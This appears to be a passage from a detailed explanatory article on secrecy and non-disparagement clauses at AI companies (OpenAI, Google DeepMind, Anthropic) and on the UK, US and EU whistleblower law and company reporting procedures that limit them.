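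| Chance of losing the $2 million | Expected loss | What she would pay to avoid the risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $20,000 | $44,000 |
| 10% | $200,000 | $407,000 |
| 30% | $600,000 | $1,020,000 |

These probabilities are all invented, and OpenAI said that it had never cancelled anyone's vested units. But the employees did not know how the company would behave, and the secrecy clause made it hard for them to share what they knew. Even the $44,000 in the top row is a lot to pay for the right to publish an article. She also takes all the risk of speaking herself, while any benefit from her warning goes mostly to other people.

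A former employee who had signed the agreement and moved to METR wrote, in reply to the count of signatories, that she could not remember financial penalties ever influencing her decisions. It had not occurred to her that OpenAI could take back her equity, and she had assumed that the clause did not cover reasonable, factual criticism. She said people at AI companies also keep quiet because ordinary confidentiality agreements already cover anything they saw at work, because companies can informally make life harder for critics and their friends, and because they want to appear neutral. Her promise still had some effect, because she wanted to be known for keeping agreements so that AI companies would trust her with confidential information.

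She is only one person, and she had sold her units the year before, but her account suggests that the equity threat had most of its effect when people signed. After that, a conscientious person might keep the promise without weighing the financial consequences of breaking it.

### Whether the clause would have held up

Departing staff had good grounds for challenging the non-disparagement clause. The Aestas agreement required them to deliver a general release of claims, which in ordinary legal usage means a promise not to sue, but it did not mention a promise not to criticise OpenAI. *Call for Attorneys for OpenAI Employees and Ex-Employees*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that OpenAI could not enforce a duty sprung on staff in this way. Under general principles of contract law, both sides must agree to the same terms, and a new duty needs something new in exchange. Staff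 had at most agreed to release their claims in order to keep their units, so OpenAI gave them nothing extra for promising not to criticise it.

The argument came with the caveats that its author had not seen the contracts or researched California law, which governed the release. OpenAI could have replied that a departing employee who confirms she has read and understood a document headed "General Release", and then signs it, has agreed to its terms.

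She had further arguments under California law. Since 2022, the state's Silenced No More Act has required that any separation agreement restricting what an employee can say about the workplace state that she may still disclose unlawful acts there. The 2024 release contains no such general statement, only an exception for sexual harassment and abuse. The Act also gives an employee at least five business days to consult a lawyer, which a seven-day deadline normally just satisfies. The release covered age-discrimination claims as well, and federal law gives workers aged 40 or over at least 21 days to consider giving those up.

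An employment lawyer who spoke to Mowshowitz defended much of what OpenAI had done as standard practice, and said that people who sign such a document without legal advice have only themselves to blame. But the lawyer thought a seven-day deadline was highly unusual and unacceptable. OpenAI seems to have extended the deadline when people insisted, but its representatives discouraged at least one former employee from taking the time to consult a lawyer.

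None of this helped former employees who did not know about it. To test the clause, a former employee would have had to breach it, wait for OpenAI to act and pay a lawyer until the case ended. The arbitration would also have been private, so her former colleagues might have learned nothing from it even if she won.

### The complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission

The dispute reached the SEC in July 2024, when a lawyer for one or more anonymous OpenAI whistleblowers sent its chair, Gary Gensler, a letter dated 1 July that referred to a formal complaint. The Washington Post made the letter public about two weeks later. In June, current and former AI company staff had published the Right to Warn letter, which asked for broader freedom to speak about risks.

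The SEC complaint relied mainly on Rule 21F-17, which prohibits any action to impede someone from communicating directly with SEC staff about a possible securities law violation.

The wording of a contract alone can break the rule. In its first case under the rule, in 2015, the SEC fined the engineering company KBR $130,000 for warning witnesses in internal investigations not to discuss the investigations without permission from its lawyers. The SEC did not know of anyone whom the warning had stopped from coming forward.

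Luskin (2024), in *OpenAI Whistleblowers File Complaint with SEC on Illegal NDAs*, lists four alleged violations in OpenAI's agreements:

- The non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC.
- Employees needed the company's consent before they could disclose confidential information to federal authorities.
- Employees had to keep the agreements secret, although the agreements themselves broke securities law.
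- Employees had to give up the financial rewards that Congress created to encourage whistleblowers.

Luskin worked for Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto, the law firm that represented the whistleblowers, so her article presents their side. The letter also seems to concern OpenAI's agreements in general, which may have varied over the years. The 2024 release supports some of the allegations better than others.

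The first allegation is the weakest against that version, because the release allowed an employee to give information to any federal agency. But this permission was hard to find. It appeared in a paragraph about lawsuits, and the non-disparagement clause, nine paragraphs later, did not refer to it. The same permission complicates the second and third allegations. One paragraph forbade the employee to disclose any proprietary information without the chief operating officer's written consent, and another forbade her to reveal the terms of the agreement. Neither had a clear exception for voluntary reports to an authority. A lawyer could have argued that the earlier permission overrode both, but an employee reading the document alone might well have thought that she needed to ask the company first.

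The fourth allegation has more support. If a whistleblower's information leads to penalties of more than $1 million, the SEC can pay the whistleblower between 10% and 30% of the money it collects. OpenAI's release required departing employees to give up any "monetary or other recovery" if an agency pursued claims on their behalf. OpenAI could have answered that this clause did not cover SEC awards, because the agency pays them out of its own fund and brings its cases on behalf of the public. A later paragraph of the release supports that reading, because it refers only to recovery from OpenAI. But the SEC had already punished a company for a similar waiver. In 2023 it fined Monolith Resources, an energy and technology company, $225,000 for making departing employees give up whistleblower awards, even though Monolith's agreements expressly allowed them to file complaints with the agency.

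### Why the rule reaches a private company

Monolith, like OpenAI, was not listed on a stock exchange. Rule 21F-17 applies to any "person", which in securities law includes companies of every kind, so the SEC does not have to show that a company's shares are publicly traded.

A private company can also commit securities violations that a whistleblower might want to report. The Aestas agreement stated that members' interests had not been registered under the Securities Act of 1933, which normally requires a company to register securities before selling them to the public. It also barred transfers that would bring the number of holders above 2,000, a level at which federal law can require a private company to register and publish regular reports. A company that is exempt from registration still may not lie to buyers of its securities. In February 2024, the Wall Street Journal reported that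 the SEC was examining whether OpenAI had misled investors. The examination followed the board's brief removal of Altman in November 2023.

The rule covers only communication with the SEC, so OpenAI's non-disparagement clause could still have barred public criticism even with an exception that fully complied.

The penalties may also be too small to change what a large company does. Monolith paid less than the $240,000 that a single employee in the example above would lose by speaking out. The SEC has sometimes imposed much larger penalties, and in January 2024 JPMorgan's securities business agreed to pay $18 million over agreements that restricted its clients. The whistleblowers' lawyers asked for significant fines on OpenAI even if it had already corrected its contracts. They also wanted OpenAI to tell all current and past employees that the unlawful terms were void.

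### Senator Grassley's questions

Chuck Grassley, a Republican senator from Iowa who has long worked on whistleblower law, obtained the letter and shared it with the press. According to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*, neither OpenAI nor the SEC immediately responded to requests for comment. OpenAI told the Washington Post that its whistleblower policy safeguarded employees' rights to make protected disclosures, and that it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its exit process.

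Grassley's staff asked OpenAI for records twice in July. On 1 August, Grassley (2024) wrote to Altman with three questions to answer by 15 August. The first was whether OpenAI had removed the restrictive terms from its employment, severance, non-disparagement and nondisclosure agreements, and Grassley requested copies of the new versions. The second was how many employees had asked since 2023 for permission to disclose information to federal authorities, and whether OpenAI had allowed it. The third was how many SEC investigations the company had faced since 2023, and how each had ended.

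The answer to the second question would have helped show how the consent requirement worked in practice, although a low number would have been hard to interpret. Employees might not have asked for permission because they had nothing to report, or because they did not want to tell their employer they were thinking of going to the government.

Around the time of Grassley's letter, Altman posted that in May OpenAI had "voided" the non-disparagement terms for current and former employees, along with its right to cancel vested equity. Voiding the terms went further than telling people that the company did not intend to enforce them. The post partly answered Grassley's first question, but he had asked for the documents, and the post did not address SEC investigations or requests to contact the authorities.

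It is unclear whether OpenAI sent Grassley a fuller reply or whether the SEC investigated the exit agreements. The SEC generally keeps its investigations confidential and can close one without telling the public, but it normally announces penalties.

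## Google DeepMind's lifetime ban on criticism

In October 2026, some of Google DeepMind's staff in London found that they had promised never to criticise Google, even after leaving the company. OpenAI had put a similar ban in its exit agreements and threatened departing staff's vested equity to get them to sign. Google's ban was in its employment paperwork, and there are no reports that the company threatened anyone's shares. Staff argued about whether the clause was enforceable, and whether it kept people quiet even if it was not.

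### How the clause became public

In 2024, Andreas Kirsch, a senior research scientist, signed a confidentiality agreement containing the clause. According to International Business Times UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*, he says he raised the clause in a formal protected disclosure in September 2026 and that nothing changed. He resigned in early October over Google's military work. On 21 October he posted the clause on X, writing that it "forbids any criticism forever" and had no exemption for protected disclosures.

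The same day, the BBC published an interview with Sofia Liguori, a research engineer whose last day at Google DeepMind had been 20 October, according to Virgilio's *Italiana Sofia Liguori lascia Google Deepmind per l'uso dell'AI in campo militare* (2026). HR NEWS's *The DeepMind Engineer Who Quit Over Gaza* reports that she had spent three years using machine learning to route electricity through power grids. She resigned over Google's growing work with the US and Israeli militaries, and told the BBC that in principle she could not criticise Google for the rest of her life.

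Both researchers objected to an agreement that lets the Pentagon use Google's models on classified systems. According to International Business Times UK's *Google DeepMind Staff Break Silence on Military AI Deals*, the agreement permits "any lawful government purpose" but restricts both domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons that lack appropriate human oversight. Kirsch told the BBC that Google seemed to have no right to veto particular uses and little ability to see what the Pentagon was doing with its models.

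Liguori's interview prompted other British staff to check their contracts, and some found the same clause. Dozens discussed it on an internal messaging platform, where a few posted an emoji reading "1984", after George Orwell's novel. The Washington Post reviewed one contract, interviewed two current employees who would not give their names for fear of retaliation, and published its report on 3 November. Wilkins (2026), in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*, writes that many staff signed the clause as a condition of employment. Nobody outside Google seems to know how many contracts contain it.

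### What Google changed

On Friday 30 October a Google executive told staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who leave. On 3 November a spokesperson said that Google had recently removed "the post-termination aspect of non-disparagement clauses" from its terms for new hires. The table shows how this affected each group.

| Who | Criticism while employed | Criticism after leaving |
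|---|---|---|
| New hires on the revised terms | Still restricted | No longer restricted |
| Current staff with the old clause | Still restricted | Forbidden by contract, but Google says it will not enforce the ban |
| Former staff who signed the old clause | No longer relevant | Forbidden by contract, but Google says it will not enforce the ban |

Google did not say whether it would amend existing contracts, and no later change seems to have become public. International Business Times' *Google AI Researchers Want Google to Remove Contract Clauses* (2026) reports that current staff want the clause removed because they think executives' assurances leave them uncertain about what they can say.

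The assurance has some legal force. As with OpenAI's messages to its former staff, a former researcher who relied on it to publish a critical article would have a good defence if Google sued her. But the English doctrine that would protect her, promissory estoppel, often allows a company to withdraw such a promise for the future by giving reasonable notice. She would also have to prove what the executive had said on an internal system she can no longer access.

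Google could remove this doubt with a short deed releasing everyone from the clause. A deed is binding under English law even if the other side gives nothing in return, so it would avoid Mowshowitz's objection to OpenAI's messages, that the company had received nothing for its promise.

### What counts as a protected disclosure

The Employment Rights Act 1996, which limited Conjecture's secrecy policy, also limits Google's clause. Section 43J makes the clause void "in so far as" it purports to stop a protected disclosure. Researchers therefore keep the right to make such disclosures even though the clause lacks the exemption, as Kirsch complained, but a researcher who reads only her contract will not learn that she has this right. The rest of the clause stays in force, which protects the employer.

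A protected disclosure has to pass two tests, one for its content and one for its recipient. On content, the worker must disclose information and reasonably believe that doing so is in the public interest and that the information tends to show something on the Act's list, which includes:

- a criminal offence;
- a breach of a legal obligation;
- a danger to anybody's health or safety;
- damage to the environment;
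- deliberate concealment of information about any of these.

Each of these can be in the past, under way or likely to happen. A disclosure can still qualify if the worker was wrong, as long as her belief was reasonable. The events need not take place in Britain or be governed by British law. But a disclosure does not qualify if she commits a crime by making it. This can exclude official secrets, which matters in a dispute about classified military work.

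The word "likely" may exclude some warnings about advanced AI from the rule on dangers. In *Kraus v Penna* (2003), a case about a possible breach of a legal duty, the Employment Appeal Tribunal took "likely" to mean "more probable than not". If a court read the rule on dangers in the same way, an engineer who saw a 5% chance that a model would help someone cause a catastrophe would not be reporting a likely danger, even though most people would find that risk intolerable. She could answer that anyone exposed to such a risk is already in danger, but it is hard to predict whether a tribunal would accept this.

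### Who may receive it

The further a disclosure travels from the employer, the more the worker has to show.

| Recipient | What the worker needs besides qualifying information |
|---|---|
| Her employer | Nothing more |
| A lawyer | She must be seeking legal advice |
| A regulator on the government's official list | She reasonably believes that the matter falls within the regulator's remit and that what she reports is substantially true |
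| A journalist, the public or anyone else | She reasonably believes that what she reports is substantially true, she is not acting for personal gain, telling this recipient is reasonable in all the circumstances, and she meets one of three further conditions |

The first of these further conditions is that she reasonably believes her employer will punish her for reporting the matter internally or to a listed regulator. The second is that no listed regulator covers the matter and she reasonably believes her employer would hide or destroy the evidence. The third is that she has already reported substantially the same information to her employer or to a listed regulator. If the failure is exceptionally serious, she need not meet any of the three, but the other requirements for going to the press still apply.

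When a tribunal decides whether a disclosure was reasonable, it considers who received it, how serious the problem was, whether it was continuing and what the employer did about any earlier report. Telling a specialist journalist about a dangerous test result would be easier to defend than posting the full technical details online, where anyone could use them.

Kirsch's September report may have met the third condition for anything it covered. But calling it a protected disclosure did not make it one. If he complained only about an overbroad clause in the contract, Google could reply that section 43J makes such a clause void but does not make it illegal to include one.

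The official list has no general AI regulator. It includes the data-protection and health-and-safety authorities and Members of Parliament, but apparently not the government's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models. An engineer who took a dangerous test result to the institute would therefore probably have to meet the same conditions as one who went to a newspaper.

The law sets no upper limit on the compensation a tribunal can award to a worker whose employer punishes her for a protected disclosure. In *Onyango v Berkeley* (2013), the Employment Appeal Tribunal accepted that a worker can also make a protected disclosure after the job has ended, so section 43J limits a lifetime clause for as long as the clause lasts.

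### Two statements about the same company

Suppose a test shows that a new model gives useful help with making a dangerous pathogen, and managers leave the result out of the company's published safety report. A researcher resigns and considers saying either "this test result was concealed" or "this company is reckless".

The first statement conveys information if she gives the date of the test and describes what it found. Concealment counts under the Act only if the hidden information itself tends to show a crime, a breach of a legal obligation, a danger or one of the other listed failures. This test result arguably shows a danger to people's health. If she had already reported it to her managers and they had done nothing, she would have a reasonable case for telling a journalist. Section 43J would then prevent Google from using the non-disparagement clause, or any confidentiality term, against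 her for making that disclosure.

The second statement is an opinion and contains no facts. In *Cavendish Munro v Geduld* (2009) the Employment Appeal Tribunal used a hospital to explain the difference. A worker who says that nobody has cleaned the wards for two weeks, and that needles were lying around yesterday, gives information, while one who says only that the hospital is breaking health and safety rules makes an allegation.

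The Court of Appeal softened this distinction in *Kilraine v London Borough of Wandsworth* (2018). It held that an allegation can count as information if it has enough specific factual content, and that the context can supply the facts. The hospital worker might, for example, point at the needles while complaining. "This company is reckless" might qualify if the researcher said it while showing a colleague the hidden test result. It almost certainly would not qualify if she posted it on social media with no explanation, and section 43J would then leave the clause in force against her.

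Many honest criticisms of an AI company fall between these two statements. Liguori told the BBC that Google's military work made her feel ashamed to work there, which is an opinion. Kirsch made a factual claim that Google seems unable to veto the Pentagon's uses of its models, but a company may lawfully sign a contract that gives it no veto. He would need a reasonable belief that the arrangement breaks a law or is likely to endanger someone. Such a belief is not far-fetched, since the subject is military targeting, but International Business Times UK cautions that the reporting does not establish that Google's models independently select targets.

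Another dispute at Google DeepMind may show how far the law reaches. An engineer whom Google dismissed in September 2025 has brought a claim in a British employment tribunal for unfair dismissal, belief discrimination and mistreatment for whistleblowing. According to Computer Weekly's *Google AI engineer claims dismissal for opposing tech sales to Israel*, the engineer had used emails, internal forums and flyers to criticise the company's supply of technology to the Israeli military. The engineer claims these were warnings that Google was failing to meet its obligations under international law to prevent genocide. To succeed on whistleblowing, the engineer will have to prove that the messages contained information tending to show such a failure, not just moral condemnation. Google says the engineer's account is inaccurate.

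A former employee may have less to fear from a lawsuit than the clause suggests, even where section 43J does not help her. Google would have to prove that her criticism caused it a financial loss, which is difficult when newspapers criticise the company every day. It could ask for an injunction instead, but under the Human Rights Act 1998 judges must have particular regard to freedom of expression and should not normally block publication before a trial unless the company is likely to win.

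English courts do sometimes enforce agreements to stay silent, however. In 2018 the Court of Appeal temporarily stopped the Daily Telegraph from publishing allegations of misconduct against a businessman, partly because the complainants had signed nondisclosure agreements. They had received independent legal advice and substantial payments, while a new employee at Google has probably accepted the clause as one standard term among many. A judge might well treat her more generously, but she could not count on this when deciding whether to speak.

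### Why keep a clause and promise not to use it

Google has not explained why it changed the terms for new hires but not the old contracts. It may want to avoid reissuing many contracts, although a deed of release would take very little work. It may also want to keep the clause for an extreme case, such as a former manager who campaigns against the company on behalf of a competitor. But Google promised not to enforce the clause and announced no exceptions, which makes that explanation less likely.

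An employer also risks very little by keeping the clause. Section 43J makes an overbroad term partly void but does not punish the employer that wrote it. The SEC, by contrast, can fine a company for the wording alone, as it did KBR. At worst, a British court will usually just refuse to apply the excessive part, and until then the whole clause may keep discouraging people.

One of the employees who spoke to the Washington Post drew a harsher conclusion: "If it's not enforceable then the reason is to basically intimidate people." This is a guess about Google's motive. A standard clause can survive for years because nobody rereads it, and some of the staff learned of theirs only when Liguori gave her interview. Such a clause can still discourage criticism, whether or not anyone intended it to.

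The best evidence that unenforceable terms affect behaviour comes from noncompete clauses, which forbid employees to join a competitor. In a 2020 survey paper covering about 11,500 American workers, Evan Starr, J.J. Prescott and Norman Bishara found that people with noncompetes were less likely to change jobs, even in states whose courts refuse to enforce them. Workers' beliefs about whether their employer would sue mattered more than the law. A survey cannot rule out other differences between people with and without these clauses, and declining a job offer is different from declining a press interview. Still, the same effect could easily occur at Google, because a researcher who has never heard of section 43J will assume the contract's terms are binding.

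Google's statement that it will not enforce the clause also changes little for people who want to be known for keeping agreements, like the former OpenAI employee who moved to METR, because they have still given their word. Deleting the clause would release them from that promise and put them on the same terms as colleagues who joined a month ago. Spider's Web's *Google rozwija potężną AI. Pracownicy żądają prawa do ostrzegania* (2026) therefore treats the difference between an assurance and a deletion as the central issue in the dispute.

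Deleting the ban would not end the fear that staff describe. Liguori told the BBC that people at Google were "scared of retaliation and putting their career at risk". A researcher can worry about promotion, references and future jobs whatever her contract says. Even without the ban, she would still owe Google a duty of confidentiality.

### Google's side of the argument

Google says that it has always encouraged open dialogue about safety and responsibility, according to NDTV. It told the BBC, in a statement quoted in Financial Express' *Google DeepMind staff resign over AI deals with US military*, that employees have dedicated channels for raising concerns safely and that strict workplace policies prevent "retaliation of any kind". It also said that its consistent process for reviewing public-sector contracts includes checking them against its acceptable use policies and AI principles. In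 response to the dismissed engineer's claim, Google told Computer Weekly that it would not dismiss anyone for sharing opinions or engaging in constructive debate in line with company policies.

The company's conduct so far fits its promise about leavers. Kirsch and Liguori both criticised Google by name in October, and there is no report that it has acted against either of them. It had also begun to fix its contracts by the time the Washington Post published its story. The company's leadership is not hostile to public discussion of AI risk either. In September Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chairman, supported a call by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, to slow the development of AI.

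Spider's Web adds a more general argument for some limits on staff. An employee who criticises her employer may not be impartial. She may misjudge a risk, lack part of the context or simply disagree with a lawful decision, and a company cannot work well if every internal dispute becomes a public leak. This is a good argument for protecting confidential information and expecting some loyalty from current employees. It is a much weaker argument for a ban on opinions that continues after the job ends, when the former employee no longer represents the company and readers can discount her views if they think she is bitter. Google seems to have accepted this for its new hires.

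### The European Union's rules

The European Union adopted its Whistleblower Directive in 2019 and gave member states until 17 December 2021 to bring their own laws into line with it. Britain had left the EU by then, so the directive has never applied there. It does apply to the London researchers' colleagues at Google in Paris or Dublin.

Under Article 24, no agreement, policy, form or condition of employment may waive or limit the rights that the directive grants. Like section 43J, this does not cover criticism that the whistleblowing rules do not protect, so the directive alone would give someone who said "this company is reckless" in Paris no more protection than section 43J gives in London. But Article 23 also requires member states to penalise anyone who hinders a protected report or tries to. Depending on national law, an employer that uses an overbroad clause to discourage such reports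 could therefore face a penalty as well as being unable to enforce part of the clause.

The directive also gives broad immunity to a person who makes a protected report. If she had reasonable grounds to believe that the report was necessary to reveal a breach, she does not violate any restriction on disclosure and is not liable for the report, including for defamation, breach of secrecy or misuse of trade secrets. She is also not liable for how she obtained the information, unless obtaining it was a crime in itself. The necessity requirement limits what she can hand over. To report a hidden test result, she might need to disclose the result and the emails about it, but hardly the model's weights.

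She can go directly to a public authority without telling her employer first. She can normally go public only if she has already reported to an authority and it has not taken appropriate action within the time allowed, generally three months and sometimes six. She can skip that step if she has reasonable grounds to believe the public interest is in imminent or manifest danger, such as a risk of irreversible damage. She can also skip it if reporting to an authority would expose her to retaliation or would probably achieve nothing, for instance because someone might destroy the evidence. Unlike British law, the directive has no general requirement that going public be reasonable.

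It is narrower than the British Act in another respect, because it covers only breaches of EU law in listed fields, such as product safety and data protection, and conduct that defeats the purpose of those laws. It does not cover a grave danger that breaks no rule. Member states may go further, and France also protects reports of a threat or harm to the general interest. Germany's law mainly covers crimes, certain lesser offences and breaches of specified rules.

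### Reporting breaches of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, a 2024 law that regulates AI systems and the most capable general-purpose models, extends the directive to reports of breaches of the Act. This extension, in Article 87, has applied since 2 August 2026. The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, opened an anonymous reporting channel in November 2025. Until August 2026, someone who used the channel to report a breach of the AI Act alone had to rely mainly on her anonymity, although the directive already protected her if the same facts also broke EU rules on, for example, data protection.

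The AI Act gives the first of the two statements a firmer legal basis. Developers of general-purpose models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk must evaluate those models, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. A researcher in Paris who found that her employer had hidden a dangerous test result from the AI Office could report a probable breach of these duties without having to show that a disaster was likely. The Act would give much less support to Kirsch's and Liguori's main complaint, because it excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes.

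How well the directive works depends on the country. Most member states missed the 2021 deadline, and in March 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ordered five of them to pay penalties, including €34 million for Germany. In a 2024 review, the European Commission found that every state had passed the main provisions, but that many had fallen short on the breaches covered, the conditions for protection and the immunity from liability. If a country's law lists the relevant EU rules one by one, the country may need to add the AI Act before a worker can rely on its courts without a dispute over the law's scope.

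A researcher in London cannot use the directive against her British employer, but the AI Act may still help her. Google has to comply with the Act for models it offers in the EU, and the Employment Rights Act covers reports of breaches of foreign law on the same terms as breaches of British law. She could therefore make a protected disclosure by telling her managers that Google had broken the AI Act. If she wrote to the AI Office instead, she would probably have to meet the stricter conditions that apply to telling the press, because the office does not appear to be on the British government's list of regulators.

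## Company promises to let staff report safety breaches

On 4 June 2024, less than two weeks after OpenAI began releasing former staff from their non-disparagement clauses, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2024), an open letter to the companies that develop advanced AI. They argued that staff were among the few people who could hold these companies to account while governments did not effectively oversee them. But confidentiality agreements stopped staff from voicing concerns to anyone except the companies. Whistleblower laws were little help because they focused on illegal acts, and no law yet covered many of the risks.

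The signatories asked each company to make four promises:

- It will not make or enforce an agreement that bans criticism about risks, or punish such criticism by interfering with vested equity.
- It will give current and former staff a "verifiably anonymous" way to raise concerns with its board, with regulators and with an independent expert organisation.
- It will let staff raise concerns with the public as well, as long as they protect trade secrets.
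- It will not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

The promise about confidential information is the most demanding for a company. Saunders explains in *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"* that trade secrets are only part of what companies keep confidential. An email in which a manager overrules the safety team is confidential, but it would not help a rival build anything. The signatories accepted that staff should try an anonymous process first, once an adequate one exists. Until then, they wanted staff to remain free to raise concerns publicly.

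All four signatories who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names. The only current employee who signed openly was Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who had previously worked at Anthropic.

### Anthropic's non-disparagement terms

A few weeks later, a critic wrote on an online forum that Anthropic had offered at least one employee a significant financial incentive to promise never to criticize the company or reveal the promise. He said he knew of no threat to vested equity. Several current and former employees replied that they had signed no such agreement. Another reader pointed out that OpenAI's staff had not seen their non-disparagement clause until they left, so the contracts of Anthropic's current staff proved little.

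Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, then confirmed part of the claim, writing that the company had routinely put non-disparagement terms in its severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. He wrote that Anthropic had never tied these terms to vested equity and had been removing them since 1 June. He added that people who had signed were free to say so, and that the company would not enforce the terms against anyone who wanted to raise safety concerns. McCandlish regretted that some agreements had been unclear about whether people could disclose them. Nanda replied that his own agreement had very clearly forbidden him to disclose it, but that Anthropic had since released him.

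An employee who turns down severance pay gives up money she has not yet earned, so Anthropic put less pressure on people than OpenAI did. But a secret agreement misleads outsiders in the same way whatever the company paid for it. One participant in the discussion defended a narrower contract, in which a company that has dismissed someone for good reason pays him not to campaign about his dismissal but leaves him free to reveal the agreement and to criticise the company about other things.

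In October 2024 Anthropic added a promise about non-disparagement clauses to its safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy*. Version 2.2, of May 2025, rules out non-disparagement obligations that "could impede or discourage" current staff, former staff or job candidates from publicly raising safety concerns. The company may still use a non-disparagement clause if it lets people raise safety concerns and disclose that the clause exists. Every later version has the same wording.

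This meets most of the Right to Warn request on criticism, although it does not mention equity. It also does not define "safety concerns". The term would clearly cover a former employee's claim that Anthropic tested a model badly, but not a complaint about pay. Someone who objected to military contracts, as Sofia Liguori did at Google, might have to argue that the objection was a safety concern.

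### The reporting procedure before and after February 2026

Anthropic also promises a procedure for staff who think the company has broken its own framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy*. It rewrote the policy as version 3.0 in February 2026, and the table compares that version with the one before it. The Responsible Scaling Officer is the employee in charge of carrying out the policy.

| | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
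|---|---|---|
| Who receives a report | The Responsible Scaling Officer | A choice of recipients, including the officer and at least one executive who does not report to the officer |
| If the report is about the officer | A separate policy will let staff escalate it to the board | At least one recipient is a board member |
| Anonymous reports | Yes | Yes |
| Investigation | Anthropic will "track and investigate" reports | Anthropic will "promptly investigate" and document its findings |
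| What the board learns | Regular updates on "substantial cases" and trends, and prompt notice of breaches that pose a material risk | Quarterly updates on all reports, and prompt notice of substantiated ones that involve a material safety risk |
| What the public learns | Anthropic will periodically release information about reports | Anthropic "may" announce a substantiated report that involves a material safety risk |

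The new procedure strengthens oversight inside the company. Under version 2.2, an officer who wrongly rejected a report could have left it out of the board's updates as insubstantial. The board now learns about rejected reports, so it can notice if managers reject nearly all of them. But Anthropic no longer promises the public regular information, and it can now choose to publish nothing even when a serious report turns out to be true.

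The rewrite also changed what counts as a breach. Under version 2.2, if a model reached a dangerous capability level and Anthropic could not show that it had the required safeguards, the company had to restrict the model's release and the training of more powerful ones. Version 3.0 commits Anthropic to delay highly capable models when it has a clear lead over its competitors, or when it has strong evidence that all of those competitors have strong safety measures. Otherwise, the company mainly promises to assess the risks and publish its reasoning in regular Risk Reports. An employee who saw Anthropic proceed without adequate safeguards in 2025 could have reported a breach, but the same decision in 2026 might not break any promise.

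Staff can also only report what they can see. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* promised to share unredacted Risk Reports with all staff who hold regular security clearance. Version 3.4, which took effect in July 2026, promises them to at least 200 employees and a minimally redacted version to the rest. Anthropic explains that some information is too sensitive to share widely in a growing company. Conjecture applied the same reasoning to its secret projects, with the same drawback. Anthropic relies on employees who have read the full report to object if the public version leaves out too much, and there may now be fewer of them.

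### One report, step by step

Suppose an engineer is one of the Anthropic employees who receive the unredacted Risk Report. She knows of a test in which a model gave useful help with making a pathogen, but the report leaves it out. She suspects a breach because version 3.4 requires a Risk Report to document the results of the company's capability tests.

She can first ask about it informally. Anthropic (2026) announced in March that it had added this option to its separate policy on reporting and retaliation, which it had updated internally in February. If the answer does not satisfy her, she can file a report, with or without her name. According to the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit, Anthropic takes anonymous reports through NAVEX, an outside company's reporting tool. This protects her better than an internal form would, but if she ran the test with only four colleagues,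 the details of the report will show that one of those five people filed it.

She then chooses who receives the report. The Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive jointly approve Risk Reports, so she would be wise to pick the executive who does not report to the officer. Anthropic must investigate promptly, but the framework sets no deadline and does not name an investigator. The officer also interprets the framework and could decide that the missing test was too preliminary to count.

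If the investigation confirms the breach, Anthropic must take "appropriate and proportional" action. It must also tell the board promptly if there is a material safety risk, as there probably is here. If the investigation rejects her report, the board will still learn of it in the next quarterly update. The framework gives her no right to hear the outcome or to appeal.

If she had accused the officer, a board member would have received the report. No such rule covers a report about the chief executive, Dario Amodei. The executives she could choose from presumably answer to him, and he sits on the board that receives the quarterly updates. She would have to rely on the other directors to ask questions.

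The procedure also sends reports no further than the board, although the Right to Warn signatories asked for regulators and independent organisations to receive them too. When Anthropic described an early version of the procedure in 2024, one reader asked where an employee should go if she was worried enough to want to tell the government. The framework gives her no way to do this, so she would have to rely on whatever rights the law gives her. An outside firm is supposed to review about once a year whether Anthropic has followed its main procedures. It might notice a mishandled report, but it does not review whether the company judged the risk correctly.

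Anthropic promises to protect people who use this procedure from retaliation. It makes no comparable promise to people who publish confidential information after the procedure fails, and no other major developer appears to do so.

### OpenAI and the other developers

OpenAI published its Raising Concerns policy in 2024, after the dispute over its exit agreements. Staff can take a concern to a manager, the human resources or legal teams, or a hotline that accepts anonymous reports. The policy forbids retaliation and confirms that staff may contact government agencies. Unlike Anthropic's procedure, it covers ordinary misconduct as well as safety concerns.

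In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that any employee could use the policy to report a violation of its safety framework. The company promised to investigate such reports and correct confirmed problems. In that passage, OpenAI neither promised the board regular figures nor named a director to receive complaints about senior executives.

A promise not to retaliate also doesn't prevent disputes about why someone was fired. OpenAI fired three safety researchers in 2026 for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*.

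In 2025 AIWI and a coalition of other organisations and academics began campaigning for AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, along with evidence that the policies work, such as the number of reports and how long the company takes to resolve them. They found that OpenAI was the only leading developer to have published its full policy. Anthropic later published its policy on breaches of the framework, but AIWI notes that this is "explicitly not" a complete whistleblowing policy, because other policies, not public at the time, cover violations of law and other misconduct. AIWI also observes that outside research partners and testing organisations seem able to use Anthropic's channel.

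OpenAI and Anthropic still appear to be the only frontier developers that have published a policy of this kind. Google, Microsoft and Meta have public codes of conduct that forbid retaliation, but they wrote these codes for their whole workforce and included little about AI safety frameworks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that have published a safety framework, which sets out what the company has promised to do about dangerous models. Most of the twelve have not published how an employee would report a breach of those promises.

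When companies publish these policies, a researcher with several job offers can compare them before she signs anything, and a lawyer can advise her without first asking her for an internal document. Publishing a policy also makes it harder for the company to weaken it unnoticed.

### The EU Code of Practice

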